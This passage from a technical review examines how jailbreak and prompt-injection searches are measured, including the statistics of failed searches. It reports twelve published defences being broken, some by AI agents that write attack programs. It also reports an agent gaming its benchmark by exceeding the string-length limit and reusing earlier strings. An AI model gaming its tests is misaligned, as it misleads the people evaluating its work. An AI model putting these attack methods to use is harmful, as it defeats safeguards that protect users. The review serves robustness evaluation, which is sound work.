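Models trained to generate attacks follow the same pattern. Liao and Sun's model learned from GCG searches on 445 requests, so it saves computation only after it has been used on roughly that many new requests, or more counting the training itself.

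The number of requests also depends on how long the attack keeps working. Boreiko and colleagues argue that prepared templates and strings have limited value because developers are likely to patch newer models against them. A string can also work less well on a different model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised strings on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, where each pass takes little compute, but the strings worked on only 15% of requests to Qwen3 8B.

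An evaluator testing a thousand requests can reuse the same preparation for all of them, but an attacker with a single goal has to do all the preparation for that goal alone, unless someone else has already done it and published the result.

### Too expensive for researchers, affordable for attackers

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) argues that compute is the natural limit on text attacks, rather than the distance limits used for images, and that defences can work by raising the attacker's costs. Ehghaghi and colleagues likewise want defenders to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. Nasr and colleagues set a higher standard, arguing that a defence lacks the kind of security that cryptography provides if a cluster of graphics processors can break it within 24 hours.

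At the prices assumed above, a full GCG run costs less than four dollars. That won't deter a serious attacker, but the cost adds up for researchers, who need thousands of runs. At 1.8 hours per run, ten restarts for each of 100 requests on five models would take 9,000 hours on one A100. Using GCG to repeat Mądry and colleagues' test of 100,000 starting points would take more than 20 years for one request.

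Another consequence is that attacks are tested on small samples. *Claudini* tested its attacks on 40 requests in one experiment and 50 in another. With 50 requests and a success rate near 50%, the standard error of each attack's measured success rate is 7 percentage points, so a 10-point difference between two attacks may well be chance. For a 5-point difference to be twice its standard error, each attack would need about 800 independent requests, which would take GCG 60 days on one processor. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) lists small datasets among the sources of noise that can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

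Fewer people check published defences, too. Researchers broke more than 50 defences for earlier kinds of models, but Schwinn and colleagues doubt this will happen again with language models, because many groups lack the resources or incentive. Rando and colleagues observe that the strongest attacks now often come from human experts, whose time isn't included in counts of operations.

Tuning an attack's settings can matter more than the choice of attack, but it is easy to skip when each trial takes a lot of compute. *Claudini* tried 100 settings for each of 25 published methods. For the best of them, the average loss fell from 3.78 to 1.70 on the targets used for tuning and from 4.02 to 2.45 on new ones. If each trial covered five targets at 10¹⁷ operations apiece, tuning one method took 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. One processor running at 10¹⁴ operations per second, about a third of an A100's theoretical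 maximum, would need nearly six days to tune one method and almost five months to tune all 25.

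## What a failed search says about robustness

When an attack finds nothing, either the model has no adversarial input within the allowed set or the search missed it. Evaluators who treat the failure as evidence of robustness are relying on an argument like this one:

1. The attack searched the allowed set and found no working input.
2. If the set contained a working input, the attack would have found it.
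3. The set therefore contains no working input, and the model is robust.

A failed search proves that no working adversarial input exists if the attack would have found any that did, but this condition is almost never strictly met. A standard GCG run tests 256,000 strings out of about 10⁹⁰. At best, the attack would probably have found a working input if one existed. How strongly a failed search supports robustness therefore depends on attack power, the probability that a search finds a working adversarial input when one exists.

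*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a test with very little power. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. The system is therefore almost as likely to pass every test as it would be without the fault.

### How far a failure shifts the odds

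Let $R$ mean that no working input exists and $F$ that the search failed. A search cannot find an input that doesn't exist, so $P(F \mid R) = 1$, assuming that the test for success gives no false alarms. If a working input does exist, the search fails with probability 1 − power. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(R \mid F)}{P(\text{not } R \mid F)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{1}{1 - \text{power}}.$$

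The table shows the probability of robustness after one failure, for two different starting points.

| Attack power | Odds multiplied by | Starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.001 | 50% | 10% |
| 11.1% | 1.12 | 53% | 11% |
| 30.6% | 1.44 | 59% | 14% |
| 90% | 10 | 91% | 53% |
| 99% | 100 | 99% | 92% |

Even when a strong attack fails, the probability that the defence is robust depends on how likely that was before the test. Researchers have broken most published defences for image classifiers, so 10% may be a more reasonable starting estimate for a new defence than 50%.

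A search's power, its chance of finding an input if one exists, is easily mistaken for the probability of robustness after the search fails. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) present SODA, a search that reconstructs a model's input from its output. They propose using it to check accusations that a model wrote something offensive. SODA finds 90% of random four-token inputs within 1,000 iterations, so if such a search fails, they conclude "with 90% confidence" that no four-token input produced the text. But 90% is the search's power, and the probability that no such input produced the text also depends on how likely one was before the search. If other evidence had already made a four-token input 90% likely, the failure would lower that only to 47%.

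### Planting a solution

When an attack finds no adversarial input, the attack may be too weak or there may be none to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, solved this problem for image classifiers by modifying the classifier so that adversarial inputs are known to exist. They keep all of the network except its last layer. For each picture, they sample random images from the inside and the boundary of the allowed region, then train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. If it separates them perfectly, every boundary image is an adversarial input, because the new classifier puts it in a different class from the original picture. An attack that finds none is then too weak to find inputs that exist.

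Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences and required the attacks to succeed on at least 95% of pictures. Eleven evaluations failed. In one, the attack succeeded on only 4% because a programming error let part of the network change its behaviour during the attack. With the error fixed and the attack running for 75 steps instead of 20, it succeeded every time. It also reduced the accuracy of the real defence from 60.15% to 1% or less.

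### Rare words from GPT-2

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues adapted the test to text, using brute force to find the solutions. They took short fragments from Wikipedia, placed many different strings in front of each one, and recorded which token the language model GPT-2 produced next. After "Barack", for example, the model almost always continues with "Obama". But when the text before it is "The first name [", a closing bracket becomes likely. When a fragment had a few such exceptions, they made the rarest continuation the target. An attack passed if it found any string that produced the target.

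Carlini and colleagues tested GBDA, which optimises mixtures of tokens, and ARCA, a gradient-guided search that replaces one token at a time. The attacker controlled between 2 and 20 tokens, depending on the test. They then repeated the tests with more tokens, which gives the attacker more possible solutions.

| Tokens the attacker controls | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Original length | 11.1% | 3.1% |
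| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Carlini and colleagues set the frequency of the target at one in a million. If this means that one string in a million works, 256,000 random draws would solve about 23% of the cases, twice ARCA's rate at the original length. ARCA may have used fewer evaluations than that, but its result is still poor for a gradient-guided search.

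The same attacks had done badly on Vicuna. The task was to make a model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens by adding up to 30 tokens before or after a user's question. The table also includes GPT-2 and LLaMA, the model Vicuna was made from.

| Model | ARCA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
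| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

The planted tests show that these failed searches are weak evidence of robustness, even though the drop from 61% to 8%, taken alone, suggests that safety training had made Vicuna robust. If ARCA's power on Vicuna was also 11.1%, a failure on one phrase raises the probability that no string works from 50% to only 53%. A failure would raise it to 51% with GBDA's power of 3.1%, and to 99% with an attack that had 99% power.

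The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many phrases had a working string. If a share $v$ of them did, the expected success rate is

$$\text{success rate} = \text{power} \times v.$$

With a success rate of 8% and a power of 11.1%, $v$ is about 72%.

From these missed solutions and the success of their image attacks, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack could make safety-trained models produce harmful output. A month later, Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture with GCG, which made Vicuna produce 88 of 100 harmful strings exactly. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr co-wrote both papers.

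### Planted cases can be too hard or too easy

A defender of the earlier results could object that the planted cases were harder than real ones, and the figures for GPT-2 support this. By the formula above, a success rate can't exceed the attack's power, so ARCA's power on toxic phrases was at least 84% when its tokens came after the question. Its power on the planted cases was 11.1%. The difference may be partly due to the number of tokens, since the attacker had up to 30 for the toxic phrases but between 2 and 20 for the planted targets.

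If ARCA's power on Vicuna had been 84%, only about 10% of the phrases would have had a working string. GCG's later success fits the estimate of 72% much better, although GCG had to produce different and usually longer strings. One possible reason, which the planted tests alone could not have revealed, is that safety training had made toxic phrases so unlikely that they resembled the rare planted targets more than they resembled toxic phrases on GPT-2.

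Planted cases can also be too easy, because they include only solutions that brute force can find. A target reached by only one string in a trillion would probably never enter the test, and real jailbreak strings may be that rare.

Zimmermann and colleagues measure how hard the test is by running a random search on the same cases. If random search does nearly as well as the attack, passing the test means little. For one defence, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and a flawed evaluation passed. They recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack never reaches that rate, it fails the test. If it does, its success rate should still be well above that of random search.

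A low score on the planted test doesn't invalidate an attack's successes, because a working input proves the model is vulnerable however the attacker found it. Four of the improved attacks that Zimmermann and colleagues examined failed the test but still broke the defences.

### The same attack on another model

Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2 for the planted cases because brute force would have taken too much computation on larger models. They reasoned that GPT-2 was easier to attack, so methods that failed there were unlikely to work on safety-trained models. This argument holds only for failures, since a method that finds most of the planted cases on GPT-2 may still fail on harder models.

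Skapars and colleagues show how much a search's power can vary. They generated random inputs, computed each model's output, and counted how often SODA recovered the exact input.

| Model | 4 tokens | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories 33M | 99.4% | 86.7% | 13.6% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 98.9% | 32.9% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 87.2% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 74.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |

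For an input of seven tokens, a failed search multiplies the odds that no such input exists by 7.5 on TinyStories and by 1.03 on the larger Qwen model. The table is a poor guide to the power of jailbreak searches, because recovering one exact input is a stricter task than finding a jailbreak, where thousands of different strings may work.

The same attack method can also produce very different results. In a 2023 competition, the organisers trained a language model to produce 100 chosen strings in response to 1,000 secret triggers, ten for each string. Competitors had to find triggers for 80 of the strings, so they knew that solutions existed. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original GCG code scored 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the model's output matches the chosen strings. The winning team also used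 GCG and scored 0.987.

The winners, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, explain in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (2024) that the organisers had trained the model to resist standard GCG. The winners cut the average search time from 120 to 17 seconds per string by tuning GCG's settings. They also changed the loss to give more weight to the target's least likely token, since one wrong token is enough to derail the answer.

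No team identified the secret triggers, and the top teams' guesses resembled them about as much as random text did. The winners' search could almost always find some input that produced a given string, but almost never the one the organisers had planted. An auditor looking for a hidden trigger therefore cannot rely on a success rate from a test in which any working input counts.

### Failures that share a cause

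An evaluator can try to make up for low power by repeating the attack. If the runs were independent and each had a power of 11.1%, forty failures would multiply the odds of robustness by about 110. But repeated runs use the same loss, the same method of proposing candidates and usually the same settings, so they may all miss the same solutions.

Suppose the attack finds a working input in 22.2% of runs on half of the vulnerable requests and never finds one on the other half. The average power of one run is still 11.1%, but the combined power can't exceed 50%, however often the evaluator repeats the attack. Forty failures then only double the odds of robustness, which raises its probability from 50% to 67%. If the runs had been independent, forty failures would have raised it to 99%.

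Experiments with images show that restarting an attack can add little. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) describes a classifier that kept 57.2% accuracy under 100 steps of projected gradient descent. When Marius Mosbach ran the attack from 1,000 random starting points, accuracy on a sample of 1,000 images was 52.9%. If each start had an independent 1% chance of finding an adversarial input where one existed, 1,000 starts would have found one for nearly every vulnerable image. Either most of the remaining images were robust, or the attack could not find their adversarial inputs from any starting point. More restarts of the same kind cannot show which explanation is correct.

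Tramèr and colleagues recommend using substantially different attacks, because very similar ones rarely give different results. On recent language models, the differences between attacks can be large. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) compares 30 attacks under the same conditions. Six, including the branching search TAP, never succeeded on GPT-5.1, while another succeeded 94% of the time. On GPT-OSS-120B, half of the attacks never succeeded, but one reached 82%. An evaluator who picked two of the 30 attacks at random would have a 24% chance of seeing no successes on that model.

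The settings of a single attack can matter in the same way. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) found in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that success rates varied substantially with these settings. They recommend testing as many settings as the available computation allows and reporting how much the results vary.

### No adversarial input, or none within budget

A failed search provides direct evidence about attackers who use the same method with the same budget. If an attack fails on all 100 randomly chosen requests, its success rate on similar requests is below 3%, with 95% confidence. This bound doesn't require an estimate of power, but it doesn't apply to better searches.

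Saying that a model has no adversarial inputs is a much stronger claim than saying that a search found none. Even if only one string in 10⁶⁰ worked, 10³⁰ of the 10⁹⁰ possible strings would work. Random draws would never find one in practice, so a model could be safe from random search and still have an enormous number of adversarial inputs.

Whether an adversarial input exists depends only on the model, the allowed set of inputs and what counts as success, but whether an attacker can find one also depends on the available search methods and the price of computation. Vicuna became much easier to attack in July 2023, with no change to its weights, because someone published a better search algorithm.

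For many practical purposes, the attacker's compute budget is what matters. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* estimates that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. The paper uses a budget of 513,000 evaluations for text and notes that one to five gradient computations can be enough for an image. But it leaves open whether the defences it tested were strong or the available searches were weak, and limiting the attacker's budget doesn't settle this.

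Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but argue that robustness against the worst inputs has barely improved. They also describe token search as "extremely inefficient and close to random search". If they are right, a failed search is still weak evidence that no adversarial input exists, though it may be good evidence that attackers with no better method would fail too.

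### Reporting a failed attack

A result such as "GCG failed on all 100 requests" is hard to interpret without an estimate of the search's power, which is how often it finds a successful input when one exists. The most useful estimate comes from testing the search on planted cases, where a successful input is known to exist, with the same model, settings and budget as in the real attack. The evaluator should also report how random search did on those cases, so that readers can judge how hard they were.

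A single success rate also doesn't show whether the attack had stopped improving. Suppose an attack has succeeded on 10% of requests after 100 steps, 20% after 200 and 30% after 300. A reader who sees only the 30% may take it for the attack's limit. A graph of success against computation would show the rate still rising, which suggests that more steps would probably bring more successes. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues advise continuing until the curve levels off and then trying twice as many steps.

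Evaluators should plot a similar curve for restarts, showing the share of requests broken after one run, two runs and so on. If the curve is still rising at the last run, the evaluator stopped too early. Once the curve flattens, more runs of the same attack will probably add little, and a different kind of attack would be more informative.

The report should also explain what counted as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested attacks that translate requests into less common languages. The success rate was 96.0% when measured by a keyword test, but only 2.7% when a language model graded the answers. In another experiment, they sent each request unchanged and sampled 100 answers. The grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, so failure on a single answer may be luck.

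An attack can also succeed without the evaluator noticing. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) found in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that widely used implementations of projected gradient descent returned the last image of a run even if only an earlier one had fooled the classifier. Liao and Sun tested the strings that GCG discards and found that it can lose successes in a similar way.

Finally, the evaluator should check whether the loss was still falling when the search stopped. Pintor and colleagues track the lowest loss found so far, $\hat L$, and compare its fall over the last ten of $n$ steps with its fall over the whole run:

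$$D = \frac{\hat L_{n-10} - \hat L_n}{\hat L_0 - \hat L_n}.$$

If $D$ is 1% or more, they consider the search unfinished. For example, if the lowest loss fell from 2.50 to 0.90 during the run, including a drop from 0.95 to 0.90 in the last ten steps, $D$ is about 3%, and the search should continue. They caution that even when a failed search passes all their checks, a stronger attack may still succeed.

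This check was designed for attacks that follow a gradient in small steps. A token search can go many steps without finding a better string and then improve suddenly, so ten steps without progress may mean very little. The evaluator should look at how long the search usually went between improvements and use a window several times that long.

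## Defences that withstood weak searches and fell to stronger ones

Papers proposing defences for language models often report that almost no attacks succeeded. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences with stronger searches, and most of the defences failed in more than 90% of cases. The defences had not changed, so the low success rates reported earlier were mostly due to weak attacks.

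### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

Most of the twelve defences are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Researchers often test these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates tasks such as handling email. Its prewritten attacks are static, meaning that they don't adapt to the defence.

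Nasr and colleagues used four methods: GCG; an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning; an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts; and a competition for human attackers. The table shows the results of the automated searches.

| Defence | How it works | Search | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model may trust | Evolutionary | over 95% |
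| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Evolutionary | over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective text | GCG | 96% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective text | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts activations that lead to harmful answers | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
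| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore planted instructions | Evolutionary | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Evolutionary | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Evolutionary | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text makes a model forget a secret | Reinforcement learning | all cases tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | Evolutionary | 95% |

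MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time against the model, a version of Llama-3.3 70B. In the 80 cases that Nasr and colleagues used, a static attack succeeded 5% of the time and the evolutionary search 96%, with a median of 37 queries per success. A working injection therefore existed in at least 96% of the cases, and the static attack succeeded in about 5% or less of the cases where one existed.

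Nasr and colleagues ran a gradient-guided attack only against RPO, so their results don't show how GCG would have done against the other eleven defences. They chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence, so the table doesn't rank the searches either. They do call gradient-guided attacks on text unreliable and recommend methods that work with whole texts.

PIGuard held up best among the filters, but it also blocked a lot of harmless text. An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without it. If its developers made PIGuard less strict, it might lose some of its apparent strength.

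### Five hundred people against one search

More than 500 people took part in the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. Nasr and colleagues compared the participants with the evolutionary search in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries each.

This comparison favours the human participants, because a scenario counts as broken if any of them broke it, while the search had only one run. If each of fifty participants had an independent 10% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 99.5% of the time. Nasr and colleagues note that several independent runs would probably help the search a great deal too.

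Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Across the competition, people found a working attack in every scenario, which is good evidence that the search missed some. The results are much weaker evidence that a skilled person beats a program given the same number of attempts.

### Agents that rewrite the search

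*Claudini*, published in March 2026 and later revised, tested whether AI agents could improve token search. The agents received the code and results of 33 existing attacks. They wrote a new search program, ran it within a fixed compute budget, read the results and wrote the next version, typically about 100 times. They wrote only the search programs, not the attack strings.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Agents wrote programs to make it approve harmful requests. They developed the programs on one request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best existing method succeeded on 19 (48%), and the best agent-written program succeeded on 32 (80%). A program from a separate run, whose agent could not see the other's work, succeeded on 30 (75%).

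In the second experiment, the agents developed programs that made three small models produce random sequences of ten tokens. The researchers then used these programs to try to make MetaSecAlign answer with one fixed word instead of following the user's instruction. The best program succeeded on all 50 instructions, while the best existing method succeeded on 41 (82%), even after the researchers had tuned its settings automatically.

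These comparisons changed considerably between the two versions of the paper.

| Target | Version | Best existing method | Best agent-written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | First | at most 10% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | Revised | 48% | 80% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | First | 56% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | Revised | 82% | 100% |

On the safeguard model, the figure for existing methods rose by at least 37 points between the paper's two versions, more than the agents' lead in either. The revised paper's appendix still gives 40% for a program that its results table lists at 75%, so the researchers presumably changed the test conditions, perhaps the compute budget. The paper describes tuning the existing methods only for the second experiment, so tuning may account for part of the agents' lead in the first.

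Measurements of older attacks vary just as much. *Sockpuppetting* reports published success rates for GCG on Llama-2 7B ranging from 23.7% to 88%. Some of the spread comes from different set-ups, but a defence tested with the weakest version would look far more robust than one tested with the strongest.

### Old parts in new combinations

The agents' best program for random targets combines ADC, the 2024 attack on mixtures of tokens by Hu and colleagues, with the altered gradient of Li, Guo and colleagues, also from 2024. An agent running Claude and another running Kimi arrived at this combination independently.

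Most of the remaining changes were to settings. One version ran 6 searches in parallel instead of ADC's usual 16, which allows each search nearly three times as many steps for the same compute. But the agents did more than tune settings. The sixth program from the agent running Claude beat the best automatically tuned version of an existing method. *AutoRISE* found a similar pattern in attacks written in natural language, where an agent that could rewrite the attack program did better than one that could only adjust its parameters.

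The few new ideas were mostly ways to escape local minima. The best program against the safeguard model starts as GCG. After using a tenth of its budget, it repeatedly takes the best string so far, replaces one to five tokens at random, and searches again from there. Replacing several tokens at once can escape the kind of local minimum that trapped single swaps at *blue blue* in the earlier example.

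The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. An agent running Claude reached a lowest loss of 0.12 on the training targets when it started with all 33 methods, and 2.12 when it started with only GCG and access to the internet.

One agent also began to exploit the test once it ran out of real improvements. It lengthened the attacker's string beyond the limit, tried one random seed after another, and started new runs from strings that earlier runs had found. These tricks lowered the loss on the training request but did not help on new ones. Such overfitting is one reason to judge automated research on targets the agents have never seen.

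### Was token search close to random search?

Rando and colleagues are much more pessimistic in their position paper. They call token search close to random search and credit human experts with many of the best attacks. Many of those attacks rely on role-play, long conversations or social engineering, which are hard to express as a loss that a program can lower. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr co-wrote both this paper and the one by Nasr and colleagues, so the two assessments are not independent.

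The comparison with random search relies on work from 2023 and 2024. *Claudini* tests it more directly by giving many methods the same compute on the same random targets. The table shows the average loss per target token on targets that the agents had not seen. The random search is Andriushchenko and colleagues' method without their handwritten template.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
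|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 12.03 | 9.82 | 9.62 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 3.55 |
| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 2.72 |
| I-GCG, tuned | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.01 |
| Agent-written program | 0.27 | 4.49 | 0.77 |

On this task, gradient-guided search did far better than random search. Random search did no better than a model that gave equal probability to all of the roughly 152,000 tokens in Qwen's vocabulary, which would have a loss of 11.9. A loss of 2.24 corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for each target token, and a loss of 0.27 to 76%.

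Existing methods did not come close to the lowest possible loss either. The attacker controlled 15 tokens and the target had only 10, so the attacker's string could hold the target and a request to repeat it. An agent running GPT-5.5 put the target into the starting string, which reduced the loss on new targets to 0.04. The researchers excluded this shortcut from the main comparison because it does not improve the search, but it shows that the tuned methods had missed strings with very low loss on Qwen.

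The agents' program isn't better on every model. On Llama-2 it did worse than untuned GCG, although the agents had used that model during development. On Gemma 2 2B it reached a loss of 1.41, compared with 0.27 for unmodified ADC.

Random targets also leave out what makes handwritten attacks effective. A good template can account for most of a jailbreak's success, but no story or argument makes ten unrelated tokens more likely. Rando and colleagues may therefore be right that token search adds little to a well-written prompt, even though it far outperforms random edits without one. In *PIArena* (2026), for example, an attack that rewrites planted instructions using a list of strategies outperformed GCG without needing the model's weights.

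The attacks in *Claudini* need access to the model's weights, which limits what the results imply for commercial models. An attacker without the weights has to search for a string on another model and hope that it also works on the target. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested this with strings that GCG had found on Qwen3-4B. They worked 25% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models but less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

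### Do people still find the strongest attacks?

Nasr and colleagues' results supported the claim that human experts find the best attacks, but newer evidence suggests the opposite for prompt injection. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report that attacks from a large public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models, while their automated attack still succeeds much more often. It uses 16 AI agents that share notes and look at one another's best attempts, and it makes 320 queries in total per scenario.

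Gemini 4 Argon was tested, without the protections that Google adds outside the model, on 100 scenarios in which the attacker had to trigger a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. When the attacker was Gemini 3.6, 3.7 or 3.8 Flash, Argon resisted every attack within 150 queries. When the attacker was another copy of Argon, 13% of the attacks succeeded within 150 queries and 34% within the full budget.

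This compared people and programs only indirectly, because the competition's participants had written their attacks for other models. People who could try many prompts on Argon itself might do much better. A model may also be more willing to carry out a harmless action than the harmful ones most benchmarks use. Still, the best automated attackers have improved enough that the 2025 comparison no longer settles whether people or programs find the strongest attacks.

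### Adaptation to the defence or a stronger search?

The defences may have failed because the new attacks were adapted to them, not because search over discrete text had improved. Image classifiers show that adaptation alone can have this effect. Attackers can follow the gradient almost freely over pixels, yet *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis found more than thirty published image defences ineffective.

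Carlini and colleagues also gave AI agents the papers and code for such defences and asked the agents to break them. The best agent broke only 21% of 51 real implementations. Another agent broke 75% of a set of simplified versions written for teaching, but only 13% of the real ones. The inputs were continuous throughout, so the agents' difficulty must have come largely from working out how each defence and its code behaved.

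Circuit Breakers, a defence for language models, is a similar case. Its designers had tested it with an attack on embeddings. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler made three changes to this attack and reached a 100% success rate on both published models. The modified attack still targeted embeddings, so its success did not come from a better search over tokens.

Nasr and colleagues also adapted their attacks to the defences. In the reinforcement learning attack, they gave the attacker model the methods section of each defence's paper. Against filters, they gave the evolutionary search the filter's confidence score after each attempt. The high success rates on defended models could therefore be due to adaptation, a stronger search, or both.

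The tests without any added defence help separate the effect of a stronger search from the effect of adapting to a defence, because the attacker had no defence to adapt to. The static attack succeeded 0% of the time on GPT-5 Mini and 30% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 75% and 100% for the evolutionary search. The search did respond to each model's answers, but nobody had designed it around a particular defence.

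When MELON protected Llama-3.3 70B, the static attack succeeded 23% of the time. The evolutionary search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence, and 95% with full details of how MELON works. The increase in this case can be roughly split into 53 points from the search and 19 from information about the defence.

An attack adapted to a defence can still be weak. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign with attacks adapted to each defence, which succeeded at most 50% of the time even though the paper had selected cases where the models were vulnerable. Nasr and colleagues had succeeded 71% to 96% of the time against the same three defences, although on different cases. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes another defence, describes an adaptive attack that never received a useful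 signal. The paper doesn't count this in the defence's favour, because a failed run "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

Kurakin and colleagues ran the experiment that most clearly separates the effects of the attacker model and the list of attack strategies it could consult. They varied both while keeping the target, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the limit of 150 queries the same. In one version, the list stayed empty. In another, it held strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. In the third, it started empty and the program added new strategies whenever an attack on the target succeeded.

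| Attacker | Empty list | Strategies from an older model | Strategies learned on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 66% | 95% |

The stronger attacker adds 56 points whether the list of strategies stays empty or grows during the test. Learning from earlier successes on the target adds 30 points for either attacker. Strategies from an older model made almost no difference to Argon, which suggests that the 30 points came from learning about this target and not just from having a list of ideas. Attacker strength and learning about the target therefore both mattered, but attacker strength mattered more.

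These attackers write whole texts, so they avoid the difficulty of token search. Only two of the cases show token search breaking a defence. Nasr and colleagues broke RPO by running Zou and colleagues' 2023 GCG algorithm on the defended model, without redesigning it for RPO. In *Claudini*, the agents developed their programs without access to MetaSecAlign, although the programs then used its gradients to find each string. The rise from 82% to 100% therefore came from a better search, not from adapting the algorithm to the defence.

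That rise is small compared with the gap in success rate between prewritten attacks and token searches. *Learning to Inject* reports that prewritten attacks on MetaSecAlign succeeded at or near 0% of the time. Existing token searches had already reached 82%, though on different tasks, so showing that the defence was weak did not require a new algorithm.
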